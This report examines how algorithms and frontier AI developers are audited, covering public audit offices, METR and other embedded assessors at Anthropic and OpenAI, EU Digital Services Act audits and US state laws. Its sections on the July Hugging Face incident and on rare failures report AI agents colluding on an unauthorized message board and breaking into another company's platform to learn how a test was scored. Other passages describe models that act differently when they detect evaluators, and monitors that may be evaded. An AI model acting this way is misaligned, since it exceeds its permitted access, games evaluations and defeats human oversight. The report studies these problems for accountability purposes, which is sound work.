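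Auditors do not need to know how to build such a model, but they need to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages, the software for examining models and the basics of cloud computing. An accountant could learn some of this in a few weeks, but learning to read another team's code takes much longer.

Auditors also need data. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of a system that officials used to score people for risk. Once its journalists had all three for a model in Rotterdam, they could examine every input and measure the model's effects on different groups. A public audit office could presumably get this material much faster, unless the agency being audited had left it with a vendor, as happened with the Dutch passport-photo software.

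### Are missing skills the reason?

A lack of skills explains why an audit office might not take a model apart, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, but it is a poor explanation for not testing what a system does. Seven of the nine Dutch algorithms were technically simple. The rules for housing benefit come straight from the law, so auditors could have recalculated the benefit by hand for a few hundred old applications, which financial auditors already know how to do.

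Auditors could test even the passport-photo software from outside, by submitting acceptable photos of people with different skin tones and comparing how often the software rejected them. They would need about 1,140 photos per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 2% and 4%. The test would take time and a statistician, but no access to the code. Audit offices can also hire consultants, as GAO did for its first major program evaluation.

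A lack of criteria is a better explanation for the slow start. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in INTOSAI's journal, notes how few guidelines were available when the Dutch auditors began. Some systems still lack criteria. For example, no law sets out how many burglaries a crime-prediction system should predict. Criteria do exist for other systems, since the law defines who qualifies for housing benefit and Canadian taxpayers are entitled to accurate answers. When the Dutch auditors wrote criteria, they asked whether agencies had performance targets, not whether the algorithms met a particular error rate.

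Habit probably influenced that choice. The Dutch auditors had checked access rights, software changes and backups in their annual audits for years, and based those parts of the framework on existing standards. They could apply the same checks to an algorithm with little new training.

Auditors have the strongest case for starting with governance when nobody knows which AI systems exist. In 2022 the Dutch government could not tell parliament how many of its algorithms made automatic decisions. Two years later, its auditors counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tried, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% were in the official register, and agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half. In Australia, 56 public bodies used AI in 2023–24, but only 15 had policies for checking it, according to the law firm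 Mallesons' *AI governance in government*. Auditors can't choose a sensible sample of systems from an incomplete list, and they have little to check if an agency keeps no performance records.

But auditors can test the most important systems on an inventory before it is complete. They may also be reluctant to move on from auditing governance because, as Schwartz said, announcing a program's failure draws them into politics.

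Later audits in Australia will show whether governance was a first step. If the tax office's monitoring system works as planned, ANAO's auditors will be able to ask for the models' error rates and check a sample themselves. So far, ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a possible further audit of the tax office, which would again cover governance, this time of data.

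## Outside assessors at frontier AI companies

A national auditor can usually demand an agency's records. Outside assessors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly work by invitation, on terms the developer has accepted. But they have technical skills that many government auditors lack, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside their companies.

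### What the safety frameworks left out

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, policies for how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

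Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check its work. Anthropic's framework provided for outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run the tests it promised, on schedule and with the right signatures, without judging whether the results were good enough.

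A wider scope would not have solved the problem on its own. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An auditor who measured the models' behavior would still have had no numerical limit to compare it with, such as the 5% cap on missed messages in the chatbot filter example.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not how well the companies kept them. A company can also do more than its policy requires, and Anthropic had already done so by letting outsiders review the substance of its safety claims.

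### Checking the developer's argument

The outsiders came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report arguing that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR then asked for more non-public evidence, which Anthropic provided in writing and in conversation. This was close to what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, because the developer made the claim and the outsider checked it.

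Such a review can go against the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

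METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

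METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

The first results of METR's deeper access show that redactions in an Anthropic report hid uncertainty from public readers. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied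 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it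 could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different subject. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI said about three of them, and Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behavior.

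| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's behavior in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
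| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, which its researchers study with Goodfire's own software |

The agreements differ in how much the assessor decides. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. In November, there was only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. During its six weeks on site, starting in early December, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

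Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Of the roles Pollitt and colleagues described for performance auditors, Goodfire's is closest to the management consultant.

The four assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research, whose agreement gives six of its staff four months inside the company, plans two reports. OpenAI can remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions if the evidence is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

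Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no such evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account, but it could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions.

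Perhaps more importantly, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. It could not tell the public, for example, if it found that such a model deceived its developers. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

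Critics said the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

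### Independence without a fee

Payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses significant free access to the companies' models. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

But an assessor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it, because the developer decides who gets access to its frontier models. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing up the pilot while it still has to negotiate the next round.

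Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, METR has too few staff, and the two are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research center it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a regulator, and the bank cannot remove them.

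Working alongside the people under review may add to the problem. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, also worries that auditors will come to see the staff as friends. But he insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because he considers a million documents as useless to them as none. These concerns conflict, since an assessor who avoids the staff to stay independent will miss what only the staff know.

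METR's record suggests that its reviews have substance. It published criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May and questioned the company's position on its own warning threshold in November. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so neither report gave the company a reason to stop anything. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR found that an important model was too dangerous to keep using.

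### What the agents did in July

Neither company's program existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

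An auditor who asked OpenAI for its rules on isolating agents, and for proof that staff had followed them, might have found no problems. The investigators instead examined the agents' actions and written reasoning, which required records that a developer holds and does not normally publish. From these records they could count how many agents took part and form a view of why, though an agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real motive.

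Testing the finished product would not have helped either, because models can do harm inside a company long before anyone outside can use them. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but evaluators across the industry often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, before such a test had taken place.

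METR had been given access to unreleased models before the July incident. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on this access to assess the risk from agents that the companies were running internally, but the assessment had a fixed window of one month.

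### Do companies act on the findings?

GAO tracks what happens to its recommendations, but researchers studying frontier AI evaluations have had to reconstruct the record from public documents. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

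The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that the evaluator had evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company. They defined such hazards as developers' own frameworks do. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

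A response counted only if the company had documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. This definition is strict. Suppose a tester shows that a certain kind of prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, and the company trains the next version to refuse. If the release notes mention "improved safeguards" without naming the tester, the study would record no response even though the company fixed the weakness.

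Companies may fix problems quietly because a detailed account of the fix could show attackers how to exploit older versions, or serve as evidence in a lawsuit that the company had released an unsafe model. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of significant findings that companies ignored, as long as the researchers found all the public responses. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share they ignored would fall to 43%, but nobody knows the real proportion. Some findings were recent, and a company that received one in August 2026 had less than four months to respond before the study appeared.

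The definition could also miss useful responses that are not mitigations. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the text. A more accurate report is useful, but it does not change the model or add a safeguard.

A company can respond publicly to a finding without fixing the problem, just as an agency can implement a GAO recommendation without improving its program. An evaluator could check by repeating the original test on the current model. If the dangerous prompt no longer works, the evaluator should also try a few variations, because the company may have blocked only the exact wording in the report.

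The Belfer Center study also found documented uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers conclude that evaluators need formal arrangements for access, response and follow-up, like those of oversight bodies in fields such as drugs, transportation and finance. Their data more firmly support the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has acted on a serious finding.

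### Three million trials without a failure

Even an assessor with full access will struggle to measure rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This falls to 5% when p × n is about 3, so an assessor who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

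If the chatbot filter had caught all 400 test messages, the assessor could have claimed a miss rate below 0.75%, well under the company's 5% limit. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

Companies run AI agents at such a large scale that even a failure rate of one in a million can matter. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, that rate would mean ten failures a month, which is a lot if each is an attempt to break into another company. An assessor who ran 1,000 trials and saw no failures could rule out only rates above 0.3%, or more than 30,000 failures a month.

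Somebody also has to recognize each failure. Reading three million transcripts at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An assessor would have to use software for most of the reading, and the software will miss some failures too.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be separate, but they talked to one another and hundreds joined the same attack. An assessor who treated 1,200 such agents as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overcount, because a single message could change how all of them behaved, and the true number might have been closer to one.

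Assessors can search for failures rather than wait for them to occur at random. They can design situations in which a model would have a reason to misbehave, or look for training that rewards misbehavior. A single example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. If the search finds nothing, however, the assessor has no simple formula for how reassuring that is, because it depends on how skilled the searchers were and how long they looked.

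### Models that respond to who is asking

The trials must also resemble real use. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

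The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the reasoning of newer models no longer shows this, so an assessor who reads it is less likely to notice that the model has adapted. Volkswagen-style cheating requires an engineer to program it, but a model could learn to adapt this way in training without anyone intending it.

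If a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of three million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to ten in a million. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will help. The assessor doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes, so they can't use this calculation to correct the result.

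Chiodo's remedy is to sample behavior when the model does not detect that it is being observed. Records of real use are one way to do this, and they can supply millions of cases without new trials. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let an assessor anticipate new problems. The objection holds for dangers nobody has yet encountered, but a model may recognize designed tests, so an assessor needs both kinds of evidence.

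Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI developers, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardized claims that an outsider could prove true or false. When companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only better at the benchmarks.

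Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is a partial answer. It sets out four claims to assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into it.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would be detectable if they did.

A single well-documented attempt would disprove the third claim. The first claim is harder to settle because a reward can encourage behavior that nobody has yet seen.

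### What evidence about process can add

Because outcome tests can't rule out rare failures, assessors also need to know how a company would catch one. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behavior. This is evidence about process, but an assessor can test much of it directly.

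Suppose an assessor wants to show that agents misbehave without detection in fewer than one task in a million. By the 3/n rule, testing this directly takes about three million clean trials. The assessor could instead show that the agents misbehave in fewer than one task in 10,000 and that the monitor misses fewer than one case in 100. Multiplied together, these rates put undetected misbehavior below one task in a million. The first claim takes about 30,000 clean trials. For the second, the assessor could plant 300 examples of misbehavior and check that the monitor catches them all. The total is about 30,300 trials, or 1% of three million.

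This shortcut gives slightly less confidence, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. It also covers only undetected misbehavior, and catching an agent does not undo what it has already done. Most importantly, it assumes that the monitor catches real misbehavior as often as it catches planted examples. An agent capable of a serious attack may also be better at hiding it. METR and OpenAI have already run one exercise to stress-test a monitor, and a good exercise would include examples designed to escape detection.

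The calculation also holds only if the monitor watches every task. If 1% of tasks run on a system that the monitor doesn't cover, nobody will detect misbehavior there, and the overall rate of undetected misbehavior roughly doubles, to two in a million. Neither the 30,000 trials nor the 300 planted examples would reveal this gap. The assessor would have to compare the list of systems where agents run with the list of systems the monitor covers, an ordinary check of records.

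## Audit mandates for large platforms and frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their outside assessors. A legal mandate requires a company to have an audit, but may still let it pick the auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has worked this way since the first audit reports came out in 2024.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had 159.1 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

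OpenAI and five other companies have also promised the White House that they will hire an external safety auditor by December 31. The European audits have detailed rules and published results, while the American promise leaves most of the terms unspecified.

### The yearly audit under the DSA

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each very large platform or search engine must hire an independent auditor every year. It also pays for the audit, as Google (2025) notes in its report on implementing its auditor's recommendations. The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company complies, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

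For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reprints the clause requiring any opinion other than "positive" to include specific recommendations and a timeframe. The platform publishes the audit within three months, according to EUR-Lex. It also publishes a report on how it responded to the recommendations, and can reject one if it explains why. The Commission can use the results in its supervision and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

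*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules for auditors, who must use representative samples and justify the sample size. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that the rules define a test broadly, to include measurements and experiments on algorithms. But Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors have to run such tests only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. They are free to test without such doubts, but an auditor who accepts the platform's documents may never have the doubts that would make testing mandatory.

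### What the published rounds found

The first round of Digital Services Act audits covered 19 services, and three large accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) audited 17 of them. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. However, 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion, and only one, the adult site Stripchat, received a fully positive one.

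KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, describes the trend as steady improvement. But its percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives negative opinions on 11 of 100 obligations one year, and the next year reaches no conclusion on five of those 11. The negative share falls from 11% to 6% (6 of 95), even though the platform has changed nothing. The actual decline in the negative share may have several causes, including the four services that had their first audit in 2025.

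Auditors most often gave negative opinions on a duty they could check case by case. Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to appeal, and 43% of the audit reports in the second round contained a negative opinion on this duty. An auditor can open a decision notice and see when the platform sent it and whether it mentions an appeal.

A third round came out around the start of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of the audits and the platforms' own risk assessments, which should make it easier to compare companies and years.

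### X replaces its auditor

The DSA's broadest duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, asking whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure.

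For example, a platform must carry out an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but none said a particular feature should have had an assessment. Saying so would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

KPMG reports that second-round auditors often combined checks of controls with "substantive" testing of these duties. Substantive testing means examining records or cases directly instead of relying on the company's controls. An auditor can examine a company's risk assessment this way without measuring the risk itself.

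FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing an open Commission investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different auditor, BDO.

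The European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that includes BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) therefore gives no conclusion on the duties for which X was under investigation. Auditors had already issued disclaimers on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round for the same reason.

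Holznagel finds no legal basis for skipping these obligations. EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the platform had not withheld evidence. An auditor can always miss something a regulator knows, and if that risk were a reason not to judge, no regulated company could be audited. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the auditors' motive, readers learn less about the duties that the Commission has most reason to suspect a platform of breaking than about its other duties.

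Changing auditors can be healthy, and some other EU rules require it. But X chose its new auditor, and could have predicted from BDO's membership of the group that the firm would withhold these opinions. In December 2025 the Commission, relying on its own findings, fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Its investigation of X's systemic risks was still open.

### Definitions supplied by the platform

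The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, but it does not define that term. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled the term at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

In its audit of Facebook, EY accepted a user's stated age as reasonable certainty. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 therefore counts as an adult in the audit, so it can't show how many children get the wrong ads. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but it published no method or error rate.

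EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY audited against the text of the law plus what it called "management's definition". For instance, Facebook decided that users post clearly illegal content "frequently" if they do so at least seven times in a year. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions is checking compliance with the platform's reading of the law. He also sees some value in the reports, because regulators and critics can now read the definitions and dispute them. At X, FTI instead ran readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were in plain language.

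### Did the auditors test recommender systems?

A recommender system decides which posts or videos each user sees. Very large platforms must offer at least one version that does not use profiling and let users choose between versions. At YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings and reported that the settings had an effect, but did not report the size of the effect. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to find.

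Campaigners had complained that Meta's option without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice did not last. EY did not mention the problem in its report. An auditor could have tested for it by selecting the option, closing the app and checking again the next day.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted it could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year, and it reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who acknowledged such limits reached negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of success led to positive ones. They read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

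EY, KPMG and Deloitte also included general disclaimers about algorithms. For YouTube, EY said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". In the second round, no service received a negative opinion on its recommender duties, but auditors still wanted more information about how platforms weigh the factors behind a recommendation.

Solarova and colleagues propose creating fictional users who differ only in age. Automated accounts for these users would watch videos for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days, and the auditor would count the ads that match each user's interests. If minors did not see significantly fewer such ads than adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

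That conclusion would be premature because a test with few accounts can miss a real difference. A game ad may also appear without profiling, simply because the user is watching a gaming video. A better test would compare two groups of minors with different viewing histories while both watch the same new videos. If each group mostly gets ads that match its history, the platform is probably profiling them. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones and that such audits are often hard to replicate.

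Small samples are another weakness. EY's reports describe checking 25 cases when there are more than 250, and at least 40 if an error turns up. If a platform gets 5% of its moderation decisions wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no errors (0.95²⁵). A clean sample of 25 rules out only error rates above about 11%. This may be enough for an automatic receipt that the software always sends the same way, but it is weak evidence about millions of decisions on what people may post.

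### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, not just confirm that they exist.

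The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". It originally had no deadlines. In December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, naming SpaceX instead of xAI:

- By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
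- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditor's contract may therefore come a month before the standards. A careful auditor would want to know the criteria before agreeing to a scope and fee, and would ask for the right to add criteria if the company's own turn out weak. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company can sign a contract, delay the audit, and still keep its promise.

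Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire specialists to attack its models, another could hire the firm that designed its controls to review the paperwork, and both would have an external auditor. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems, so the public may see only what the company chooses to release.

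### California, New York and Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bill. The law also sets rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it yearly.

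An Illinois auditor will also need criteria, and if these come mainly from the developer's framework, the audit could repeat the problem with "management's definition" under the DSA. The auditor will find it hard to fail a developer whose risk limits rely on words such as "acceptable", as limits in the 2025 frameworks often did.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require an outside audit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The report adds that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York is not on the Transparency Coalition's October 2026 list of states that have laid the groundwork for third-party audits, so Illinois seems to be the only one of the three with an audit mandate.

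In 2026 California lawmakers turned to regulating the auditors themselves. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license independent verification organizations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

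These laws could produce qualified auditors without giving them any work, since developers in California don't have to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no comparable licensing system.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can support. An AAL-1 audit matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about particular systems. For AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public evidence, accepts fewer claims without checking them, and examines the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

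At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. TÜV's auditors never came close to doing this at the breast implant maker PIP. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI developers or sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. They have relevant experience but also stand to gain from a larger market for these services.

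A single scale can obscure why an audit deserves more or less confidence. Grading independence and evidence separately would show, for example, how the Dutch state auditors' work differs from New York City's bias audits:

| Audit | Independence | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithms | Strong | Weak |
| New York City hiring software | Weak | Moderate, if the data are sound |

Two grades would help a customer decide what to ask for next. They would not change who appoints or pays the auditor, how much access the auditor gets or whether anyone acts on the findings. Someone independent would also have to assign the grades, because auditors would be tempted to grade themselves too highly.

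### Private auditors, licensed auditors and government testers

The table below compares the main proposals for who should do the audits. California and Virginia have not settled many details of licensing, so the licensing column shows the likely arrangement where the laws don't specify one.

| | Private auditors, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* | State-licensed auditors | Federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
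| Appointment | Company, on standard terms that prevent it from shopping for a lenient auditor | Company, from a state list | Government, if the company volunteers |
| Pay | Company, until a better model exists | Probably the company | Taxpayers |
| Scope | Misuse, unintended behavior, security and social harms, across the company | Standards still to come | Advanced models |
| Access | Model internals, training, records and staff | Depends on the state | Models before release |
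| Publication | Public summary, full report to the board | Required in Illinois | Review rules still unpublished in September 2026 |
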